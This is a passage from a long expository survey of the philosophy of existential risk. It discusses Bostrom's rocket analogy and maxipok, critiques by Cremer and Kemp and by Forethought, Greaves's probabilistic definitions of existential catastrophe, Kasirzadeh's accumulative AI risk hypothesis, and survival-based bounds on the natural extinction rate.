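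Bostrom's own account also gives a reason to stay put, since he attributes most of the existential risk in the foreseeable future to technologies that nobody has developed yet. A civilisation that stopped would avoid much of that risk, though not the risk from weapons it already had. But he and the Future of Humanity Institute doubt that it could stop. The Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that even a great effort to halt technology would probably fail, and that the resulting conflict, or one side giving up a technology alone, could easily increase the risk. This political claim is plausible and gives a better reason to expect hovering to fail than the fuel tank does, but it is much less certain than the behaviour of a rocket. Economists have since built models in which stagnation makes catastrophe certain, but they too have to assume that some danger remains when growth stops.

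There is also no known equivalent of escape velocity. An engineer can calculate from the Earth's mass and radius that a rocket at the surface needs a speed of about 11 kilometres per second to coast away from the planet. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is technological maturity. A mature civilisation could have many self-sufficient colonies, so that a disaster on one planet would not kill everyone. It would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice would help it foresee and prevent threats.

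These are reasons to expect less danger, but Bostrom does not claim that maturity is enough. He thinks the later risk is "perhaps extremely low" if humanity gets the setup right, and in some of his flawed futures humanity reaches maturity already doomed to decline. Although an engineer can check a rocket's speed during the flight, nobody knows how to check whether a civilisation has the right setup.

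In Bostrom's rocket analogy, thrust is also the only control that matters, and more of it is better. His argument about the order of arrival involves at least three quantities that can advance at different rates, so it could sometimes favour slowing down. A reader who remembered only the rocket might think Bostrom recommends speed in general. Bostrom himself says the analogy fails here, because engineers can calculate the best rate of fuel consumption, whereas minimising existential risk "has no known solution".

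### Existential security and other trajectories

Ord's aim of "existential security" is closer to the older ideal, because it is a condition humanity could remain in. Existential risk would be low and stay low, but population, wealth and technology could change. Ord wants humanity to reach this condition first and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its future. This order fits the argument from moral uncertainty better than heading straight for technological maturity does, though maturity might turn out to be the only way to get the risk low enough.

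Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Ord has the order wrong. Existential risks are threats to humanity's potential, so people would have to know what that potential is before they could tell whether they were secure, but Ord leaves that question to the Long Reflection, after security is reached. Cremer and Kemp anticipate the reply that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would rule out many good futures whatever the right values are. That reply works well for extinction but is less convincing when a measure against catastrophe would also rule out a way of life that some people think is the best one.

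Seth Baum and colleagues, in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), sort possible futures without making one of them the goal. Civilisation might stay broadly as it is, suffer a catastrophe, change fundamentally through new technology, or expand into space. They also think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical changes, but they give it its own category, whereas Bostrom would count a permanent status quo as a failure. People who disagree about which futures are good can still use this scheme to discuss which are likely.

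### Technological maturity as the destination

Cremer and Kemp mainly object that Bostrom's definitions leave humanity with only two possible outcomes, technological maturity and existential catastrophe. Bostrom had defined existential risk so that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be a disaster, and they quote his 2002 remark that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risk "would therefore be nil". They expect most people to find it strange to put a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.

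Bostrom points out that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, but this only partly answers his critics, because he also writes that the failures other than extinction are "of comparable seriousness". Cremer and Kemp, however, go too far when they describe failure as anything short of fully exploiting all available matter, since a mature civilisation could leave its powers unused.

The definition also affects the advice. The Future of Humanity Institute gives five reasons against stopping technological progress: some technologies reduce risk, a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, people may have other reasons for wanting technology, a halt would probably fail and might do harm, and there are easier ways to reduce risk. Only the second depends on making maturity the goal. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction could accept the other four, but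 would have to weigh them against the danger of continuing, and would not treat a halt as bad in itself.

Cremer and Kemp think writers on existential risk give too little attention to stopping dangerous technologies because they treat technical progress as more or less inevitable. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and an international convention of 1976 seems to have curtailed further research. The case shows that states can give up a line of military research, but not that they would give up one that promised a decisive advantage. The Institute also makes exceptions for particular technologies, such as biological weapons, so the disagreement is mostly over how many exceptions there should be and how well bans work.

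Cremer and Kemp have a stronger objection to developing technologies in a safe order. Somebody would have to know, years or decades in advance, which inventions will protect people and which will endanger them, and then speed up some and slow down others across the world, even though the inventions depend on one another. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this is easier than a simple ban. Bostrom's argument shows that the order matters, but he does not explain how anyone could control it.

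Bostrom's proposal would still work without technological maturity as its goal. One could call a trajectory sustainable if it probably avoids extinction and permanent tyranny, whether it leads to space settlement or to a modest civilisation on Earth. Which is safer would then depend on the risks along each path.

### Maxipok and the futures in between

Bostrom's test for comparing paths, **maxipok**, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In his rocket analogy, this means choosing the burn with the best chance of reaching space, even if it uses up the fuel sooner.

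Maxipok differs from the better-known maximin rule, which recommends the action with the best worst-case outcome. In the worst case, humanity is about to be destroyed whatever anyone does, perhaps by a change in the state of empty space that began in a distant galaxy long ago. Maximin would therefore recommend enjoying the time left. Bostrom presents maxipok only as a rule of thumb for people trying to benefit humanity impartially.

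Any rule that counts only the probability of an OK outcome treats all OK outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, challenges maxipok on this point. It separates the effect of an action $x$ into two parts. Let $P_x$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and $K_x$ the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities if that person simply wastes the time or money. If a future after a catastrophe counts as worth zero, the gain from the action is

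$$P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term, the only one that counts under maxipok, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

The paper's main example is a choice about world government. In the example, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and the risk that they do so this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If a future in which civilisation survives without that government is worth 1, the first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05. Following Maxipok means choosing the government, even though this lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

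The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the same 1% risk recurred in every century, the chance of surviving six centuries would be about 94%. A government that removed the risk permanently would then be worth the 5% loss, ignoring the value of the years before a catastrophe. Bostrom might also say that such a government carries a risk of permanent tyranny, which counts under maxipok. He makes that point about global surveillance in a note. But in the example the loss is mild and there is no further risk, and in that case maxipok does give the wrong answer.

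Maxipok would do little harm if the second term were always small. Bostrom acknowledged in 2013 that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. Forethought's paper calls the precise form of this idea **Dichotomy**, the claim that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth little or nothing and the other very good, and that no action can produce anything in between. Dichotomy would justify maxipok given two modest assumptions, that people can change the chance of landing in the bad cluster and that differences within a cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters.

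Bostrom's own reason for expecting two clusters is that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. Humanity would only have to get close enough to that course to keep improving towards it. One argument for this supposes that people soon have all they want for themselves but can always find more good to do. Once they were rich enough, they would spend most of their money on doing good, even if their wish to do so were weak.

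*Beyond Existential Risk* offers several replies. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his present wishes. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no natural limit, and rivals who each want to be the richest can compete without end. People who do spend everything on their ideals may have the wrong ideals and, for example, fill space with temples. These replies also weaken the argument from option value, which assumes that a wiser humanity will probably use its options well.

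A second defence is that value may have an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on a restored Earth might be nearly as good as any future could be, so almost every future without a disaster would come close to the limit. For this defence to work, the limit would have to be within reach of most such futures but well above what humanity has already achieved. It is much harder to believe that badness has a limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems far worse. If it has none, very bad futures could differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one of them less bad could be worth more than preventing extinction. Someone who took this view might even conclude that humanity's survival is bad on balance, which would not support maxipok.

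The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, in which case futures that used their resources that way would be very good and the rest nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence about human experience is mixed. Dostoevsky described seconds of bliss, brought on by his epilepsy, for which one might give up ten years of life. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. The paper reaches no firm conclusion.

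Its best argument against Dichotomy applies even if the third defence is right. Different groups may divide up the resources of the future. If the group that uses them best controls 30% of space and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Slightly increasing that group's share would make the future better without necessarily changing the probability of existential catastrophe. The argument is weaker if value has a low upper limit, because a small share might be enough to get close to that limit. In that case, the argument works only if other groups produce things with negative value.

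Refuting Dichotomy does not by itself refute maxipok. The paper shows that Dichotomy would be enough to justify the rule, but other facts might be enough too. For example, reducing existential risk might be much easier than making other kinds of lasting improvement. The paper considers an extreme version of this, in which the effects of everything short of extinction fade over time. Even a global dictatorship would then eventually fade, so the right rule would be to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, a narrower rule than maxipok.

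*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that view because some conditions could become locked in. Artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely. Groups that settled other star systems might be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could be permanent. According to the paper, lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, though this estimate isn't based on a model. If such lock-in is possible, it also weakens Bostrom's claim that humanity can't remain in its present band of development. A society that could keep its institutions unchanged forever might also be able to keep its technology at the same level.

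Bostrom already accepts part of the critics' view. He writes that a temporary fall in welfare could be worth it for a "slightly more efficient" use of humanity's potential over the long run. A slight gain in efficiency would not turn a catastrophe into an OK outcome, so it doesn't count under maxipok. The paper's remedy is to pay attention to any event whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, whether or not it threatens a catastrophe. One could also keep maxipok and count more of the mediocre futures as existential catastrophes, but that would require deciding how much of its potential humanity can lose before the outcome stops being OK.

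## When a catastrophe counts as having happened: definitions since 2015

Under Bostrom's definition, the destruction of humanity's potential has to be permanent. People living under a world dictatorship could rarely be sure that it would last forever, and it is unclear whether a regime that probably will, but might not, counts as an existential catastrophe. Philosophers have since tried to settle such cases by defining the catastrophe itself, mostly in terms of probability. Because risk is also a matter of probability, a large enough rise in the risk of extinction is already an existential catastrophe under some of these definitions.

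### Two totalitarian regimes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They test it on a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades, and everyone dies. Under the simplest definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. But the regime had already ruled out a good future, and something was bound to end humanity eventually. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over, as Bostrom's definition allows.

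They then change the example to give humanity a slight chance of escaping from the regime. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it is not, the term leaves out something that people have the same reasons to prevent. If it is and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to have been temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential can be lost by degrees, and they propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". "Value" here means whatever is worth wanting, and the expectation uses objective probabilities.

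Some invented numbers illustrate the definition. Suppose that extinction now and life under the regime are both worth 0, that the future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, and that an escape would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of escape, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later closes the last way out, expected value falls to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that these are two existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that was left. The first destroys 99 times as much value as the second, so the number of catastrophes is a poor guide to how much humanity has lost.

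If people do escape, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an **existential eucatastrophe**, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". They suggest that the origin of life was an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly raised the expected value of the Earth's future. Any later step towards intelligent life that was unlikely to happen would also count as one.

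Greaves gives an abstract model in which existential risk and existential hope are two descriptions of the same thing. For example, suppose the future is worth 100 if some project succeeds and 10 if it fails, and the odds are even. The expected value is 55, so success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45. Improving the odds of success then both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If success were already 95% likely, the expected value would be 95.5, so failure would still be a disaster but success would add only 4.5.

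Another difference is that people think of catastrophes as events. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond the Earth might be a eucatastrophe, but never founding one doesn't happen on a particular day. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about planets where life could have arisen but didn't. It would be odd to say such a planet suffered a catastrophe for billions of years.

### What "potential" could mean

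In *The Precipice*, Ord returned to defining an existential catastrophe in terms of potential, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Michael Aird's 2020 guide for Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's explanation that this includes nearly complete destruction, with "some remote chance of recovery" left. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape therefore seems to count. Ord leaves the threshold vague, and Aird would prefer the definition to mention "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, so that nobody takes it to require total destruction.

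Ord also chose not to specify how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. In a note, he considers equating it with the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so on this reading extinction might not reduce humanity's potential.

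Her other objection uses a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A regime takes over the world and is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is the same as before the takeover. If humanity's potential depends only on that future, the takeover has not reduced it, although nearly all the probability has moved to much worse futures.

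Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves replies that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because humanity is not expected to act well. A locked-in tyranny, for example, would be no cause for concern if everyone, including the dictators, followed the best policy.

Greaves thinks the sensible way to allow for changes in probability is to identify potential with expected value, in which case it is less confusing to talk about expected value directly. She admits that this argument isn't conclusive. An alternative is to define potential as the best future with at least a 5% chance of coming about. Greaves anticipates something like this in a note, where she says that any distinction between live and bare possibilities must depend on how probable they are, and that this leads naturally to expected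 value. But a cut-off gives different results from expected value. If an event lowered the chance of a splendid future from 90% to 40%, more than half the expected value would be gone, while potential in the 5% sense would be unchanged. The drawback of the cut-off is that a fall from 5.1% to 4.9% could be an existential catastrophe.

### Value that is actually lost

Greaves's 2024 paper in *The Monist* also considers a definition without probabilities. On this *ex post*, or after-the-fact, definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, which excludes value that doesn't depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens.

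Under an after-the-fact definition, people often cannot tell at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. If rebels overthrow the regime in its second year, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, but it was still an existential risk because it had a 99% chance of turning out to be such a catastrophe.

The definition may also include too much. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people meet and which children are born, and a century later one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Under the definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe, because it led to the loss of most of humanity's future. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. Calling the act a catastrophe wouldn't justify trying to stop people from helping strangers, since refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny.

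One way to avoid this result is to count only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. But most of the harm of extinction or permanent tyranny is spread over the long future that humanity would otherwise have had, so this restriction would exclude the clearest examples. Another option is to require that the loss follow fairly predictably from the event. Greaves thinks anyone who goes this far might as well use an *ex ante*, or before-the-fact, definition in terms of expected value.

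### Three ways to measure a loss of expected value

The value of each possible future is fixed, so an event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities of those futures. A definition therefore has to specify which probabilities matter and what it means for an event to change them.

Greaves begins with evidential probabilities, which measure how likely something is on the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. Comparing these before and after an event would not work as a test for catastrophe, because extinction would leave nobody to become more pessimistic, and bad news can make people much more pessimistic without making anything worse.

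In Greaves's example of bad news, **Secret lock-in**, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms and reasonably hopes to win within a lifetime, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. Intuitively, the takeover was the existential catastrophe, and the rest of humanity would only be learning about it if they found out that the regime was permanent.

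**Conditioning** is the usual way to update on evidence. It discards every possibility in which a proposition is false and rescales the rest. Let $V$ be the value of the future, $p$ the evaluator's evidential probabilities, $C$ the proposition that the event happens, and $X$ the proposition that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. The event is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V;\,p]-E[V;\,p(\cdot\mid C)]>\alpha\,\bigl(E[V;\,p]-E[V;\,p(\cdot\mid X)]\bigr).$$

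The left side is how much expected value falls if the event happens. The right side is a large fraction, $\alpha$, of the loss from immediate extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$ but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. If extinction is worth 0, the event has to destroy more than a fraction $\alpha$ of expected value.

Suppose the resistance thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is worth 0 and eventual freedom is worth 100, so the expected value is 90. If the resistance discovers conclusive evidence that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 0, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves says one could accept this conclusion, because it would not lead to foolish choices. The resistance cannot make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She still prefers a definition that distinguishes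 a catastrophe from evidence of one.

**Counterfactual imaging** achieves this by asking what would happen if the event occurred. Each possibility in which the event doesn't happen passes its probability to possibilities in which it does, in proportion to the chance that each would come about. Philosophers use the same operation in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that is evidence of a good outcome but does not cause it. With $p_C$ for the probabilities after imaging, the condition becomes

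$$E[V;\,p]-E[V;\,p_C]>\alpha\,\bigl(E[V;\,p]-E[V;\,p_X]\bigr).$$

Finding evidence that the regime is permanent would not make it permanent. The probability of a temporary regime therefore stays at 90%, and is assigned to possibilities in which the resistance finds misleading evidence. The expected value remains 90, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. The takeover does count as one, because it would have made the future worse.

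**Objective chances** do not depend on what anyone knows, so here Greaves can compare them before and after. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the chances at an earlier and a later time, and $c_{1,X}$ the earlier chances imaged on immediate extinction. An existential catastrophe occurs between the two times if

$$E[V;\,c_1]-E[V;\,c_2]>\alpha\,\bigl(E[V;\,c_1]-E[V;\,c_{1,X}]\bigr).$$

In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery fell almost to zero when the regime became permanent. The discovery did not lower it further, so the discovery again does not count as an existential catastrophe.

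The objective chances Greaves has in mind are those people use to describe the everyday world, in which a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads whether or not physics is deterministic. They cannot be the chances of fundamental physics, because if the basic laws are deterministic, whatever happens had a chance of 1 all along, and no event could change the expected value of the future. But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels and may assign different chances. A definition based on objective chance would have to specify a level, or else whether an event counts as a catastrophe would depend on the level used. Greaves finds that complication unhelpful and leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging.

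All three conditions assume that extinction would be very bad. Some people deny this, perhaps because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. If the expected future is worse than extinction, the right side of each inequality is negative, so even an event that makes no difference would satisfy all three conditions. Greaves accepts that people who hold such views need a benchmark other than extinction.

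### Catastrophes that everyone already knows about

Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, and everybody has known this ever since. In 2023, everyone's evidence already includes the takeover, so neither conditioning nor imaging on it changes expected value. It therefore seems false in 2023 that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes.

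She replies that "was" may refer to an earlier evaluation. The takeover certainly qualifies relative to the evidence people had before it. She also compares the problem to a familiar one in the philosophy of science, where a theory seems to gain no support from facts that scientists already knew. She thinks that problem must have some solution, which should also work here. Definitions based on objective chance avoid the difficulty because they compare the chances in 2009 with the chances in 2011, whatever the date of the evaluation.

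Evaluating the takeover from an earlier date helps only if the date is early enough. If everyone could see by 2009 that the takeover was nearly certain, imaging on it from the evidence available in 2009 would lower expected value only slightly. Greaves allows for this by using the probabilities from before the takeover occurred "or was determined to occur". The catastrophe then counts as happening when the outcome became unavoidable, as with the regime and the supervolcano.

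Using objective chances is a problem if the expected value of humanity's long-run future was never high. For example, a comet might have been on course for the Earth since before humans evolved, with humanity never having any chance of deflecting it. Given the chances relevant to comets, humanity's future would never have had much expected value to lose, so the impact would kill everyone but would not be an existential catastrophe by this measure. It would count as one under the evidential definition with imaging, provided the evaluation uses the evidence from before astronomers saw the comet. This case seems to give a better reason to prefer evidential probabilities than the choice of level does.

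### When a rise in risk is itself a catastrophe

Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 10%, so expected value is 90. Scientists then find an easy way to make a weapon that could kill everyone. The chance of extinction rises to 95%, and expected value falls to 5, a loss of about 94%. This exceeds even the stricter of Greaves's thresholds. Under the definition based on objective chances, an existential catastrophe has occurred, although nobody has died and humanity may still survive.

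Imaging gives the same result if people's evidence tells them how dangerous the method is, because this discovery would change the future and not just reveal it. The definitions disagree more about the other cases:

| Definition | Takeover with a 1% chance of escape | Discovery of the weapon | News that a regime is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
| Value actually lost | Yes, unless people escape | Only if it leads to extinction | No |
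| Loss of the best future still possible | No | No | No |
| Expected value, conditioning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value, imaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected value, objective chances | Yes | Yes | No |

The definitions in the first three rows distinguish risk from catastrophe, since a high probability of disaster does not by itself satisfy any of them. Ord's own wording is ambiguous on this point. He allows a "remote chance" to remain after a catastrophe, and a 5% chance of survival might qualify, but people whose civilisation is still undamaged have not obviously lost their potential yet, even if they have only a 5% chance of keeping it.

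There is a case for calling the discovery a catastrophe. Preventing it would be worth 85 units of expected value, nearly as much as preventing certain extinction, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted the term to cover events that people should try equally hard to avoid. But the label seems strange when the people involved could still have a good future. They would normally say that they face an enormous existential risk. Under the expected-value definitions, they have already had one existential catastrophe, will probably have another when somebody uses the weapon, and will have had a eucatastrophe if the danger passes.

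Greaves's example of objective chance provides a milder case. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Suppose, unrealistically, that such a war would certainly have ended humanity, and that the chance had been close to zero before the crisis. At the upper end of Kennedy's range, the crisis cut expected value by about half. With $\alpha$ at 90%, this loss is well short of an existential catastrophe, but at 50% it is on the borderline, even though the crisis ended without a war.

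Over long periods, a much smaller rise in risk could count as an existential catastrophe. With a constant risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would last about 1,000 more centuries on average, compared with about 100 at 1%. If every century is equally valuable, a technology that permanently raised the risk from 0.1% to 1% would reduce expected value by about nine tenths. Its arrival would be an existential catastrophe under an expected-value definition with a threshold of 50%, even though humanity would still have a 99% chance of surviving each century.

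If catastrophes can be undone, the probability of never suffering one is no longer the probability of a good long-run future. Counting a dangerous invention as both a rise in the hazard rate and a catastrophe would count the same danger twice. Estimates of how the hazard rate changes are therefore easier to interpret if "catastrophe" means extinction or a loss that has become irreversible.

### Adding permanence

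The definition Greaves prefers uses evidential probabilities and imaging, and requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. She adds the permanence condition because of a case she calls "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In this case, a powerful sadist in the 21st century creates an enormous number of people whose whole lives are torture, more people than would be expected to live from 2200 onwards. These people have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

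Brief suffering with enough victims would involve as large a loss of value as extinction. Greaves doesn't deny that this would be terrible, but she excludes it because the realistic dangers all lower expected welfare across the whole future, and a narrower definition keeps attention on those. Someone who thought brief, vast suffering was a realistic danger would have a good reason to drop the condition that excludes it.

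Permanence could also restore the distinction between risk and catastrophe if it were judged by what actually happens. The loss caused by discovering the weapon would then be temporary if humanity survived and the danger passed. But this reading would bring back the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's definition. People could not know whether a takeover with a 1% chance of escape was an existential catastrophe until the regime had fallen or humanity had died out. Greaves wants to count such a takeover as a catastrophe even if a eucatastrophe follows.

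In a note she suggests another reading: a loss is permanent if, from any later date onwards, a large fraction of the future's expected value is gone. The sadist's crime fails this test, because it doesn't affect the expected value of the years after 2200. The weapon seems to pass it, because people calculating on the day of the discovery would find every later century much less likely to contain anyone. The condition therefore excludes brief disasters but still counts a large rise in extinction risk as a catastrophe.

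Vasco Grilo (2024), in an online commentary on Greaves's paper, welcomes the condition for a different reason. Greaves uses "humanity" as short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved, such life would have been absent only temporarily. Grilo estimates that if an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humans, the chance that no such species ever evolved would be only about 0.05%. Bostrom, by contrast, counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe even if another intelligent species follows.

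Grilo treats the wait for a new intelligent species as random, with an average of 132 million years, and assumes the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that none evolves in that time is then $e^{-1000/132}$, or about 0.05%. This average is twice the 66 million years since the dinosaurs' extinction, to allow for further asteroid strikes. A single interval is very weak evidence, especially since nobody would be here to measure it if intelligence had not evolved. If the average wait were a billion years, the chance of no successor would be about 37%. Grilo also expects other intelligent species to be roughly as good as humans, and the argument depends heavily on this.

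### Whether it has to be a single event

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to its point of no return, even if the disaster unfolds long afterward. Aird's guide quotes him on climate change, where the worry is that people alive now might "all but lock in" a disaster that comes much later. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years include any catastrophe whose point of no return falls within that time.

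An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster when it happens. Ord thinks that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present condition, locking in that condition would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer straight away, but the decision may already have ruined its prospects. Other examples are a world that permanently fails to recognise some serious injustice, and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines cannot feel.

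In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), Kasirzadeh thinks that research on AI has concentrated too much on sudden events. She quotes Ord, who uses "catastrophe" in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that is bad in sum. In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In her **accumulative hypothesis**, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems gradually weaken society, until a trigger it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

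Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have made it almost impossible to establish facts in public. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, people no longer trust the authorities enough to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems threatened civilisation by itself, but each made the next one harder to contain.

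In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of existential risk from AI would have to become more complicated to include further causal mechanisms.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but it gives little reason to think that survivors could never rebuild. Without such a reason, her scenario is a global catastrophe but not yet an existential one.

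The scenario also has less to do with when a catastrophe happens than the contrast with Ord suggests, because a long build-up of causes can still have a decisive moment. If society in 2040 would probably have coped without the cyberattack, the attack is the existential catastrophe. If society had become so fragile that some shock was almost certain to destroy it, most of the expected value was lost before the attack, just as it was lost before the supervolcano ended the totalitarian regime.

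A series of small losses can have no decisive moment. If forty-four separate events each permanently destroy a tenth of the remaining expected value, together they reduce it from 100 to just under 1, which is about as bad as the takeover with a 1% chance of escape. But no single event comes near a threshold of 50%, let alone 90%. If an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive event, this series doesn't count as one, even though humanity has lost nearly everything.

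Greaves's definition in terms of objective chances can handle this case because it compares two times and does not depend on which event caused the difference. An existential catastrophe has occurred between the first loss and the last, though it cannot be dated more exactly. The number of catastrophes then depends on which two times one compares. At a threshold of 90%, any twenty-two successive losses are enough for a catastrophe, so the same history could contain one or two.

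The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* criticises the standard terms for drawing people towards rules of thumb and away from expected value. In the case of the forty-four losses, someone who looked only for existential catastrophes might see no reason to prevent any of them, even though each destroys a tenth of the remaining expected value.

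## Has the level of risk changed? Evidence and estimates

The best evidence about the hazard rate before modern technology is that humans have survived. That evidence concerns natural dangers and, strictly speaking, only extinction. Nuclear weapons are about eighty years old, and other human-made dangers are newer still or do not exist yet. These dangers have very little history, so most estimates of their risk come from asking people what they think.

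### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of the human species to estimate the natural risk of extinction. This method accounts for unknown hazards because humans have survived those too. Adding up the probabilities of known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave them out.

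"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant extinction rate $\mu$ per year, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance of lasting $t$ years is then $e^{-\mu t}$. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, a species has about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so humans could have survived that rate with some luck. At 1 in 14,000, the chance is less than one in a million, so rates above that are almost impossible to reconcile with human survival.

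An earlier starting point gives a longer record and therefore a lower ceiling:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so far | 1% chance | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
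| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The true rate could be far below any of these ceilings. If it varied over time, the ceilings apply to its average over the whole period. The 10% figure is the chance of surviving at a given rate, not the chance that the rate is correct. Someone who initially considered a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate close to zero equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 9%. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate should give it a higher probability.

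Later writers often cite the figure of 1 in 870,000, which depends on the most generous assumption, that the two million years of the genus *Homo* can be treated as a single record. Several species in the genus died out during that time, but the genus survived as long as any one of them did. Its record is a fair guide to *Homo sapiens* only if our species is now at least as hard to kill off as the whole genus used to be. This further assumption is plausible because humans number in the billions and live on every continent.

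Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their results with extinction rates for other animals. Estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. This is well below the ceilings based on 200,000 years but above the tightest ceiling, 1 in 870,000, so the comparison gives that ceiling less support. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and have a varied diet.

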